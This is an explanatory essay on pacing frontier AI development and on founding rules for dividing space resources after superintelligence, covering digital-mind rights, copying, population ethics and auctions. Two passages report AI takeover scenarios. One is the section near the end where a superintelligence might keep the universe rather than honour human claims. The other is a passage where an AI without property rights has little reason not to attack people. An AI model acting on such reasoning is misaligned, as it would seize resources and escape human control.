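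Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction, while a patient with a year to live might not accept any delay.

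Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments finally seek a global agreement. But he says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. That limits how long the companies can wait without China's agreement.

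In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can lower the risk by training and testing their systems carefully. The writer Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work and moderate caution are enough. Zvi also objects that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence itself, encourages other companies to race.

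Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a central problem is who gets to choose the pace of AI development. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

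On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
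- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. By February 2026, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling in less than five months, and it has been doubling faster since, according to an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute reported in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At that rate, AI will complete tasks more than five times as long by the time the leaders meet. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait for the summit.

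On the day of Burnham's announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The article also reports that in September Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails. The four guardrails don't set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, so even if every G20 government signed and honoured the compact, two of them could agree that a new model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

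## Rules on creating minds

Suppose Carl spends part of his share on a computer that runs a new person. The computer takes nothing from Ana or Ben, and no signal from it reaches their planets. The test for what can be split makes this a shared question only if they mind. But the test covers only holders, and the new person, who has the most at stake, isn't one. She never agreed to the division, she owns nothing, and Carl can switch her off. He might mistreat her. Even if he doesn't, she may ask for a share of her own and a vote on shared questions, which would leave the other holders with less of both.

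A couple can have only a limited number of children, and each takes nearly two decades to grow up. A digital mind runs on a computer, so its owner can copy it like any other program, and each copy starts as an adult. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of a lifetime. If one mind and all its copies each made another copy every month, they would outnumber humanity in under three years. People may dispute whether such minds have experiences.

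### A floor of treatment

The ban on slavery and torture in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets a minimum standard of treatment that every holder owes to everyone in their share. Holders have a reason to forbid cruelty but not Ana's curtains, because cruelty has a victim, who would object even if every neighbour approved. Sen's paradox is about people who mind what others do within their own rights, so it does not apply to Carl hurting a prisoner, which he has no right to do.

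Slavery and torture are hard to define, though. The scenario's supplement on space says that even an advanced superintelligence might have to think hard about where the limits lie, including what makes an experience negative and whether a bad experience is acceptable when a very good life depends on it. For example, someone who simulates a whole human life, including toothache and grief, may be hurting a person or giving her a life she is glad to have.

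Slavery is no easier to define. Suppose Carl builds a mind that loves washing dishes. He pays it nothing, and it would stay even if he offered to let it go. This mind is a slave if slavery means working without pay or any real alternative, but not if it means working against one's will.

People might also cause suffering without meaning to create anyone. If Carl asks an AI how a town would react to a famine, the AI might simulate the residents in such detail that the simulated people really starve. Some writers call this mindcrime. A ban on it would make some predictions less accurate, and enforcing the ban would mean inspecting an AI's calculations as well as its actions.

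One critic of the scenario asked why delegates shouldn't have their AIs solve the rest of moral philosophy before dividing the universe, if the AIs are wise enough to settle what torture is. One author agreed that leaving such problems to AIs is basically right, but conceded that it may be very difficult to make AIs that good at philosophy. Without such AIs, holders would have to set the floor themselves, with something like today's understanding of pain.

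Courts already enforce bans that nobody can define exactly. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that AI systems should respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as schooling. They count an action as respecting human rights if a particular court system would judge that it does. The court would ask which rights are relevant, whether the action interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference. An AI could learn from past cases to predict the court's judgment before it acts. Most rights can give way to other concerns, as when free speech conflicts with privacy, but international law allows no exceptions to the right not to be tortured.

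People can sign a list like this for different reasons, which is an advantage. A religious believer and a utilitarian can both agree to ban torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even authoritarian governments to accept the list, since no government wants dangerous AIs violating rights in its territory. That motive is weaker inside a share, where the floor protects people from the share's own holder. A holder who wants to mistreat his own creations would sign only if signing were a condition of getting a share.

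The list also depends on existing consensus, which hardly extends beyond humans. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect rights for animals, and perhaps digital minds, to follow once people agree on them, but Carl could create billions of minds before then.

Even with full negative rights, those minds might not live long. Ana can grow her own food if everyone leaves her alone, but a digital mind stops running if nobody pays for its electricity. Its right to life is partly a claim on somebody's power supply, which makes it a positive right. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if today's software habits continue, owners may keep deleting outdated minds and replacing them with the newest version. Huge numbers of adult minds would then die very young, even if nobody tortured or enslaved them. A rule against deleting minds would prevent this, but it would require Carl to keep every mind he created running for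 as long as it wanted to live.

### Exit and indoctrination

Another critic of *AI 2040* thought banning slavery and torture came nowhere near making it safe to give religious fanatics large parts of the universe. A defender of the scenario suggested adding exit rights, which would let people leave a share they didn't want to live in. Someone raised in a strict religious colony could then move to Ben's desert.

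She would first have to know that the desert exists, afford the journey, and find someone willing to take her in. Ben might welcome one refugee. But if Carl creates a billion miserable minds and they all leave, exit rights put the burden of housing them on his neighbours. He could even threaten to create such minds unless his neighbours paid him. The founding rules could make Carl pay for the refugees' new homes, but only until he ran out of resources.

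Digital minds could travel as data, which would be much cheaper than travelling by starship. But sending a file normally leaves the original where it was. If Carl releases only a copy of a prisoner, there are now two people, one of whom is still imprisoned. An exit right for digital minds would have to ensure that nobody stays behind unwillingly.

Exit rights are also useless to someone whose upbringing has left her unable to imagine leaving. The scenario's defender admitted that a rule against brainwashing is harder to write than one against slavery, but doubted that settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. The critic replied that AI could stop them from changing. Once believers can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, some will, and others will follow to prove their loyalty.

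The defender thought this would affect only a small part of the universe, and suggested forbidding people from making permanent commitments when they have no idea what they are giving up. This rule would protect adults who choose to join a colony, but it would do less for their children, who would grow up among people whose AIs never let them doubt.

Someone who designs minds doesn't need to indoctrinate them, because he can build them to want what he wants. Shulman and Bostrom consider a mild version of this, in which designers make new minds that reliably support the rights of existing humans. They recognise that many people would object to genetically engineering a child to respect her parents, even if they approve of teaching her to. But a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, while a child already has natural ones that genetic engineering would override. An engineered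 child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the ones her parents chose, and a well-designed digital mind might not.

These differences make it less likely that the design itself wrongs the mind, but they don't make the mind's consent good evidence that its life is going well. Carl's dishwasher would consent to almost anything that involved dishes. A floor that relied on complaints and departures wouldn't protect a share full of such minds, because they wouldn't complain or leave however badly they lived. Somebody, perhaps one of the nightwatchmen that Forethought proposes, would have to check how they were living and judge it by a standard that Carl hadn't designed them to accept.

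### Ninety copies

Imagine that the universe has only ten holders, each with 10% of its resources. Carl makes 90 exact copies of himself, so there are now 100 people, and 91 of them are Carl. If the rules give everyone an equal share, the Carls get 91% between them, and each of the other nine holders drops from 10% to 1%. If everyone also gets a vote, the Carls win whenever they agree.

The others would have good reason to copy themselves too. If all ten holders make 90 copies each, every group is back to 10%, but there are now 910 people with about 0.11% each, compared with the 10% each holder would have had if nobody had made copies.

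Fixed shares remove this incentive. Carl's 10% stays at 10% however many copies he makes, so each of the 91 Carls gets about 0.11% while Ana keeps her 10%. But a copy created this morning is 91 times poorer than Ana because of a decision made yesterday. He remembers making that decision because he has all of Carl's memories, and Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. A child or a newly designed mind has no such memory, so nobody can say that she chose to be poor.

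A welfare system faces the same problem. Suppose a fixed fund pays a hundred humans ten times what each needs to survive. If 900 digital minds then qualify for equal payments, each recipient gets exactly what a human needs, and adding more minds leaves humans with less than they need. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If other costs fell in the same proportion, each digital mind would still receive 120 times what it needed and could spend the surplus on more copies.

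The holders could also require creators to provide for the minds they create, or could limit how many they create. The table shows what happens if Carl creates as many minds as each rule allows, up to 90, and splits his share equally with them.

| Rule | Minds in Carl's group | Each of them has | Each other holder has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | 91 | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed shares, no limit on copying | 91 | 0.11% | 10% |
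| Every new mind must start with at least 1% | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| One new mind per holder | 2 | 5% | 10% |

Shulman and Bostrom test whether such rules are fair to digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They imagine people who can pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would probably intervene, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or by rationing permits to have children.

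A bond makes the creator pay and gives the new person something to live on. But it also means that only the rich can have many children, and holders would have to agree on the amount. Someone content with eighty years in a small simulated town might think a few solar panels were plenty, while someone who hopes to live for a trillion years would want far more. A designer could also keep the bond low by creating only people with modest ambitions.

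Rationing births is harder for digital minds than for humans, because one digital mind can use far more computing power than another. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years every year and need proportionally more computing power. Carl could also build one gigantic mind instead of a million small ones. Fixed shares already limit the total computing power he can use, so a birth limit protects the other holders mainly when new minds can claim resources from outside their creator's share.

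New minds might be able to do this if the founding rules left some resources for later. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* suggests allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell for a future competition or civic process. A commenter objected that people could win the later rounds by cloning themselves or by quickly producing offspring who share their aims. The author replied that clones could count as one entity, and that forcing one's aims on offspring who aren't clones might violate their rights.

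Counting the Carls as one claimant makes sense on the day Carl copies himself. A thousand years later, one Carl may be a monk and another a horse breeder, with nothing in common but a childhood, and giving them a single claim would seem unfair. But if copies get separate claims once they are different enough, Carl has a reason to make copies that differ just enough to qualify. The rule about offspring also requires someone to distinguish forcing aims on a child from bringing her up, which makes a ban on brainwashing hard to write.

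Votes raise a similar problem. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to share their voting power with their copies, so the 91 Carls would have one vote between them. Carl then couldn't win elections by making more copies of himself. But the other nine holders would have 90% of the votes in a population of 100. If they voted to let owners delete copies at will, the 90 copies at risk could not stop them. The holders could prevent this by giving copies a veto over any change to the minimum standard of treatment, even if the copies had little say over anything else.

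### Which minds count

All these rules assume that a copy of Carl has experiences. If it behaves exactly like him but has none, perhaps nobody suffers when its owner mistreats it, and a share given to it may benefit no one.

Shulman and Bostrom borrow two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the first, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one has a brain and the other runs on a chip. Under the second, whether they were born or built makes no difference either. An exact digital copy of Ana with the same experiences would therefore matter as much as Ana. But people who doubt that a computer can feel anything could accept both principles and still deny that the copy matters.

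*Digital Minds* suggests that conscious kinds of AI may have little commercial value, in which case there might never be many of them. But some influential researchers are trying to make AI more capable by giving it features that certain theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, which makes information available throughout a system. If conscious AIs prove useful, companies could copy them in enormous numbers.

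Some philosophers think a being can matter morally even without experiences, for example because it has preferences. But a designer could create minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. The designer could create billions of these minds, all of them satisfied. If the number of satisfied minds determined who got resources, the designer could claim most of the universe on their behalf, even though none of them would want any of it.

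The holders might require less evidence to protect a mind from torture than to give it a share. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a billion of Carl's minds can suffer. Banning their torture would take little from the other holders and may prevent a billion cases of it. Giving them equal shares would take nearly everything the other holders have, with a nine in ten chance that nobody benefits. The drawback is that minds that do have experiences would remain in Carl's share, with no property, until someone could prove that they have them.

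Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists what rights AIs should have, if any, among the questions people still need to work out. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *We may lose the exceptionalism of biological life* expects people to accept human-level AIs as full members of humanity. The contributor would extend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to them, starting with its ban on slavery and the right to recognition as a person before the law.

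Giving AIs rights could also help prevent conflict, whether or not they feel anything. An AI that can't own property or make contracts has little to lose by attacking people, and people who expect an attack have a reason to shut it down first. If the AI can earn and trade, both sides may do better by keeping the peace. But the AI has this reason for peace only while trading with humans is worth more to it than what it could take from them. An AI that can make a cheap copy of itself for every job may soon have no use for human workers. The holders could give property rights to the first AIs without promising the same to every copy, though the copies might then have as little to lose as the first AIs did before they had rights.

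Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that gets far more wellbeing from the same resources than any human could. If resources went to whoever gained most from them, super-beneficiaries would get everything. Some people would rather avoid this problem by not creating such minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, opposes creating beings with greater moral status, power or capacity for wellbeing than ours, because of what humans might then have to give up for them.

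One of their reasons for thinking such beings possible is evolutionary. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its chances to reproduce, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A designer could create minds whose pleasures are as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom mix up two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could be very numerous. The difference affects which rules would help. If Carl's copies outweigh Ana only because there are so many of them, a limit on births or a bond solves the problem. But a single mind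 that gained a thousand times as much as Ana from every star would have a strong claim to her stars even if Carl never copied it.

The holders could reject all such claims and favour humans. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, which would be hard to combine with one vote per mind. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, but warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans. They add that favouring those closest to us might not mean favouring humans, since someone may be closer to an AI assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

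### Adding happy people

Holders who agreed about which minds can suffer would still disagree about whether to create them. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about whether it is good to create more people. Suppose Carl can leave a galaxy empty, fill it with a million happy people, or fill it with the same million plus a thousand who are miserable because of a design flaw. Each happy life counts as +10 and each miserable one as −10, and nobody alive today is affected.

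| View | How it ranks Carl's options |
|---|---|
| Total: add up everyone's wellbeing | Happy people only (10 million), then the mixed population (9.99 million), then empty (0) |
| Strictly person-affecting: only people who already exist matter | All three are equally good |
| Asymmetric: there is no reason to add happy lives, but strong reason not to add miserable ones | Empty and happy people only are equally good, and the mixed population is worst |
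| Asymmetric with offsetting: as above, but enough happy lives make up for miserable ones | All three are acceptable |

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting idea by saying that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people." In its strict form, the idea implies that we have no moral reason to spare future generations the effects of climate change, because they don't exist yet. Most people reject this conclusion.

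If no design is perfect, Carl must choose between an empty galaxy and the mixed population. Someone who holds the total view thinks leaving the galaxy empty wastes a million good lives. Someone who holds the asymmetric view without offsetting thinks filling it creates a thousand victims for no good reason. Giving each of them a galaxy doesn't end the disagreement, because the thousand would be just as miserable in someone else's galaxy.

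They could more easily agree on a strict minimum standard of treatment. Preventing the thousand miserable lives raises the total by only 0.1%, so on these figures someone with the total view wouldn't give up much to prevent them. But if designers can make intense bliss, they can probably make intense misery too. If each miserable life were a thousand times worse, the thousand would cancel out the million happy ones. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect measures against extreme suffering to be an important part of any policy that people with different views could support, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off.

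They also propose a compromise on resources, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. For someone who holds the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because the total is so large. If people can reach 4 billion galaxies, 0.01% of them would give each person now alive about 5 million stars. The 90% estimate assumes that a small share of the resources is enough to give people all they want. Someone who wants to live as long as the available energy allows would lose nearly all of those years.

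Shulman and Bostrom think making the bargain last is harder. Once digital minds vastly outnumber humans, they could vote to take the remaining 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making most of the new minds happy and inclined to keep the bargain, including when they design their successors. But whoever designs most of the voters largely decides how they vote, so the holders would have to agree on the design before anyone built the minds.

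They would also have to agree before Carl fills his computers. Until he does, on a person-affecting view, preventing the new minds from existing wrongs nobody. Once they exist, the same view gives their interests as much weight as Ana's. By acting first, Carl could create obligations for every other holder, including those who would have voted to stop him.

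## The rules of the division itself

Limits on copying, bonds for new minds and the ban on torture all belong to the founding rules. Holders can't bargain over these rules as they might over a mine or a planet, because nobody is a holder until the rules exist. Whoever writes them has to answer at least seven questions:

1. What do the rules divide, and what stays in common ownership?
2. Who are the first claimants, the beings entitled to a share?
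3. What makes two shares equal: their mass, their usable energy, how easy they are to reach, or how much their holders value them?
4. Does every claimant get the same amount?
5. Can holders sell their shares?
6. When do they receive them?
7. Who can change the terms afterwards?

"An equal share for everyone" answers only the fourth. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations received the same share and split it among its citizens, each Tuvaluan would get about 140,000 times as much as each Chinese citizen, because Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and China has 1.4 billion. Giving equal shares directly to people avoids this, but it requires a cut-off date. About 360,000 babies are born each day, so setting the date one day later would add that many claimants. A baby born after the cut-off would own only what her parents gave her. Minds that people create later raise the same problem on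 a far larger scale.

It also matters whether governments or citizens hold the shares. One critic of *AI 2040* fears that a deal with China could give a dictator permanent power over as many as 10⁵² future people. Naming citizens as the owners wouldn't help much if their government could order them to hand everything over.

The rules could divide income instead of stars. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. An authority that owned the sun's light on everyone's behalf could rent it out and share the rent in the same way. Each person's equal share of the light would be more than 2,000 times the power all of humanity uses today. There would be plenty for everyone for a long time, and charging rent during that time would only discourage the first companies from building collectors in space. But if the authority waited, a company that already collected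 a tenth of the sun's light might refuse to pay. Forethought also warns that a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system.

### What makes two shares equal

Counting galaxies is a poor way to measure shares, since some have trillions of stars and others fewer than a million. Measuring mass is better but still misses a lot. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive matter with the mass of a hundred billion suns. Most of Ana's is in young stars, and most of Ben's is in white dwarfs, the remains of stars that have burned out, so Ana has far more starlight.

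Better technology could close that gap. Fusing hydrogen releases less than 1% of the energy in its mass, while matter spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole can release up to about 40%. Burnt-out stars would be almost as good a fuel for this as fresh ones. Whether the cousins have equal shares therefore depends on machines nobody has built yet.

Holders may also care how quickly the energy arrives. A red dwarf with a tenth of the sun's mass shines about a thousandth as brightly but lasts hundreds of times longer, so it suits a holder willing to wait. Others will care how close together their matter is. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that people can gather only so much matter around one star, and that communication between computers around different stars involves long delays. A thousand scattered stars may therefore not suit someone who hopes to become one enormous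 mind.

Distance matters even to people who have no such plans. Each year, the expansion of the universe puts roughly one in five billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of range. If 20 billion are reachable now, that is about four a year. Delaying the first launch by a century would lose about 400 galaxies, a tiny fraction of humanity's total, but the people who were supposed to receive those galaxies would lose their whole share.

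The rules could instead try to make everyone equally satisfied. Suppose there are 110 galaxies, and each one adds 10 to Ana's satisfaction but only 1 to Carl's. They are equally satisfied when Ana has 10 galaxies and Carl has 100. Carl gets ten times as many because he is harder to please. If people can redesign their own minds, this rule gives everyone a reason to become harder to please before the division.

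### Dworkin's auction

In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to divide things equally without first agreeing on what each thing is worth. He imagined shipwreck survivors on a rich, uninhabited island who accept that nobody has a prior claim to any of it. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as money. An auctioneer proposes a price for each item on the island and adjusts the prices until everything sells. If anyone asks to split an item into smaller lots, the auctioneer starts again.

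When the survivors are content to stop, nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, because they could have bought that bundle with their own shells. Dworkin calls this the envy test, but he doesn't think passing it is enough. Someone could trade everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret and give each survivor an identical supply. Nobody would envy anybody, but a survivor who hated eggs and claret could fairly complain. Turning every star into identical blocks of computing power would also pass the envy test, but it would leave Ana nowhere to plant her forest.

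Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each have 150 tokens to spend on 30 nearby galaxies and 300 distant ones. Ana and Ben value a nearby galaxy as much as 50 distant ones. Carl only wants raw material, so he values all galaxies equally. Everything sells when a nearby galaxy costs 10 tokens and a distant one costs half a token. Ana and Ben buy 15 nearby galaxies each, and Carl buys all 300 distant ones. Carl ends up with twenty times as many galaxies as Ana, but neither would swap their share for the other's. All three are better off than if each had received 10 nearby galaxies and 100 distant ones.

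The table shows how the result changes with the founding rules. Dina is a possible fourth claimant.

| Founding rules | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three claimants with 150 tokens each | 15 nearby | 15 nearby | 300 distant | nothing |
| Dina also gets 150 tokens and has Ana's tastes | 10 nearby | 10 nearby | 300 distant | 10 nearby |
| Dina also gets 150 tokens and has Carl's tastes | 15 nearby | 15 nearby | 150 distant | 150 distant |
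| Three claimants, but nearby galaxies are not for sale | 100 distant | 100 distant | 100 distant | nothing |
| Tokens match wealth: Ana 100, Ben 50, Carl 300 | 20 nearby | 10 nearby | 300 distant | nothing |

Only the last division fails the envy test among the claimants, because Ben would rather have Ana's galaxies. We can't use the test to choose between the other four, or to decide whether Dina should be a claimant or whether the nearby galaxies should be for sale. Admitting Dina would take a third of Ana and Ben's galaxies if she shares their tastes, or half of Carl's if she shares his. So people who all believe in equal tokens may still disagree about who should get any.

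Bidders also need to know what ownership allows. Carl will pay more for a galaxy if he can dismantle it, so the auctioneer can't find the right price until bidders know whether the rules allow it. The envy test only compares what people have. Even if Ana wants nothing Carl bought, she may be afraid of what he will build with it.

Dworkin recognised that equal purchasing power doesn't protect people from bad luck, such as blindness from birth. He would compensate the unlucky according to the insurance people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk. Holders could similarly insure against finding that somebody already lives in their galaxy. If this happened to one galaxy in a hundred, a reserve of slightly more than 1% would be enough to replace all the occupied ones. But by the time news arrived from a distant galaxy, the replacements might be out of reach.

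### Dividing the stars by wealth

*If the stars were given out today* calculates how many stars people would receive if stars were divided in proportion to present wealth. It uses Toby Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, five times the figure in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, and assumes 100 billion stars in each. The world's private wealth was about $450 trillion in 2022, so people would receive about 4.4 million stars for each dollar they own. If people settled only the Milky Way, a person would need about $4,500 of wealth to receive one star.

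| Personal wealth | Share of people | Average stars per person, Milky Way only |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 400 |

Equal division would give everyone about 13 stars, which is more than anyone with less than about $57,000 would get if shares matched wealth. Dividing by wealth would give the 26 people with more than $50 billion about 25 million stars each.

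With the whole reachable universe to divide, even people in the poorest group would average about 3% of a Milky Way each, or some three billion stars. It is hard to imagine wanting more, unless a person hopes to live as long as her energy lasts. The 26 richest people would average about 5 million Milky Ways each. Once AI did all the work, the common arguments that inequality rewards hard work or that markets need it would be weak.

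An auction for money would favour the same people. If buyers were willing to spend everything humanity owns, about $500 trillion, on 20 billion galaxies, the average price would be $25,000 per galaxy. By one estimate, the lowest plausible price is $250 per galaxy, which would total 1% of the world's assets. If the galaxies sold for less than that, some later government would probably call the sale unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

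Governments might reject both equal shares per person and shares by wealth. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and roughly 30% of its private wealth, and some of its leaders might hope to get more than either rule would give the country by reaching space first. The division would then depend on what each side could take if talks failed.

Suppose Ana and Carl are dividing 100 galaxies. If they don't reach a deal, each can seize 20, and the fighting ruins the other 60. They agree to split the 60 that a deal saves equally, so each gets 20 plus 30, or 50. Then Carl uses 5 galaxies' worth of resources to build a fleet that could seize 40. A fight would now ruin only 40, so he demands the 40 he could seize plus half of the 40 that a deal would save, which gives him 60 and leaves Ana with 40. Ana responds by building her own fleet, and they return to 50 each, but each has wasted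 5 galaxies' worth of resources.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* credits the scenario with describing this danger. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the years of fastest AI progress competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Agreeing early on a rule that ignores power would remove that incentive, provided the powerful accepted it. If Carl could already seize 70 galaxies, for example, he would do better by fighting than by taking an equal share.

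### The AI 2040 space plan

The Space Governance Plan is the fullest recent design for dividing space. AI Futures Project published it with *AI 2040* in July 2026 and lists it under "Speculative Analysis". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. Other countries join later and receive access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces but, according to *Introducing Plan A*, hardly any say in the decisions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 and advises human governments on settling space.

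The scenario's epilogue distributes claims on space resources widely and lets people trade them for property on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes several other ideas from the epilogue and the plan:

- Holders might have to wait before selling their claims, though the plan itself calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- Governments could release 10% of resources at once, another 10% after a century, another 10% after a millennium, and so on.
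- People who had behaved altruistically could receive 10%.

In the sentence Forethought quotes, the plan's nightwatchman has the narrower job of stopping colonies from sending probes to seize others' resources. One of the scenario's authors, who would leave most of these decisions to AIs, explained that the team wanted to show what the answers might look like.

Releasing resources in stages would waste very little, since a thousand-year wait would put only about 4,000 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. It would also give people time to notice mistakes in the first round before starting the second. But somebody would have to keep settlers out of the unreleased galaxies, and whoever did well in the first round could use what they gained to win the next.

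The size of the first stage matters more than the number of stages. Ten per cent of the reachable universe is 2 billion galaxies. The critic's alternative first allocates only the region within 1,000 light-years, which contains very roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. Allocating it would leave nearly everything undecided. It might also leave people unsatisfied, in which case they would compete fiercely over the first round.

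The reward for altruism would be enormous. Suppose a million people qualified for the 10%, and the rules divided the other 90% equally among 8 billion people. Everyone would receive 2.25 galaxies, and each of the million would get 2,000 more. People would therefore put a lot of effort into looking altruistic. The judges could count only what people did before they knew about the reward, but then the reward wouldn't encourage anyone to behave better.

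They would also have to agree on what altruism is. A missionary may have given her life to saving souls, and an animal rights activist may have gone to prison for breaking into a fur farm. Whether either deserves 2,000 galaxies depends on the same moral disagreements that made people want to divide the universe.

### Selling a galaxy

The critic mainly objects to tradable claims. If people can sell galaxies for property on Earth, those who were rich when powerful AI arrived can buy up most of the universe and keep it forever. Expecting this also encourages people now to take reckless gambles to get rich in time, and to oppose safety measures that might delay their payday. Another commenter thinks permanent inequality wouldn't be stable, since people with more property can use it to change the laws and take property from those with less. The critic would still be grateful for the future in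 *AI 2040*, and places it between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well things might go.

Russia tried something similar in 1992, when the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation wiped out people's savings that year, so many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled much of the country's industry. People in *AI 2040* would be under much less pressure to sell, since everyone receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035. But a rich person may still not care about a galaxy she will never see, and may trade it for a beach house.

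How much the rich could buy depends on how cheaply people sell. The 1.5% of people with more than $1 million own about $214 trillion. If a galaxy cost $25,000, they could buy 43% of the 20 billion galaxies by spending everything they have. If it cost $250, they could buy all of them for just over 2% of their wealth. One commenter expects prices to stay high, because most people will care at least a little about their part of the universe and there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

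The critic would forbid all sales, including indirect ones such as using a galaxy as collateral or leasing it for a thousand years. There are precedents. Many countries ban the sale of organs, Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery. But for someone with a trillion years to live, a thousand-year lease is the same fraction of her life as two and a half seconds is of an eighty-year life. A ban designed for human lifespans may be much too strict for longer ones.

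A complete ban would also prevent the trades that make division attractive. If the founding rules gave everyone the same mixture of nearby and distant resources and prohibited transfers, the two sides in Nardo's model would each get 50.5 instead of 100. The critic suspects nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if only by mining it and sending the output home. That may work for an asteroid, but not for the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe will have made the return journey impossible by the time a probe arrives.

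The rules could ban sales but still let people swap one piece of space for another. An initial auction with equal tokens would have much the same effect, since everyone could choose the kind of galaxy they wanted and keep it. Swaps would be harder to police than an auction because people could use them to disguise sales. Ana might trade nine galaxies for one, then receive a beach house from a friend of the buyer a week later. To stop this, somebody would have to decide which swaps were fair, and would again need to measure what a galaxy is worth.

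### Would anyone honour the claims?

All these rules are useless if nobody respects the claims. Lermen, whose doubts about owning galaxies came up earlier, asks readers to imagine being the superintelligence. It could use the universe as it likes, or give it to a much less intelligent species that might later replace the superintelligence with another AI. Lermen thinks we shouldn't be surprised if it keeps the universe.

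Even if AIs were obedient, whoever controlled them could decide whether to honor the claims. Owners of capital have influence today partly because nobody can build a factory without capital. If a small machine could make almost anything from dirt and sunlight, other people would have little need for the owners' cooperation. A commenter on Lermen's essay adds that technological revolutions often give new elites a chance to overthrow old ones, as when industrialists replaced landed aristocrats. Scott Alexander replied that no AI executive could take over without help from people in government and business, who would have reasons to keep money and property much as they are.

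Another reply is that anyone who controls a large part of the solar system's matter and energy could build weapons to defend it. This may be true, but it protects only people who already control resources. A poor person whose claim is to a galaxy no probe has reached can't use that galaxy's resources to defend her claim. If force upholds property, the shares people end up with may reflect military strength more than the founding rules.

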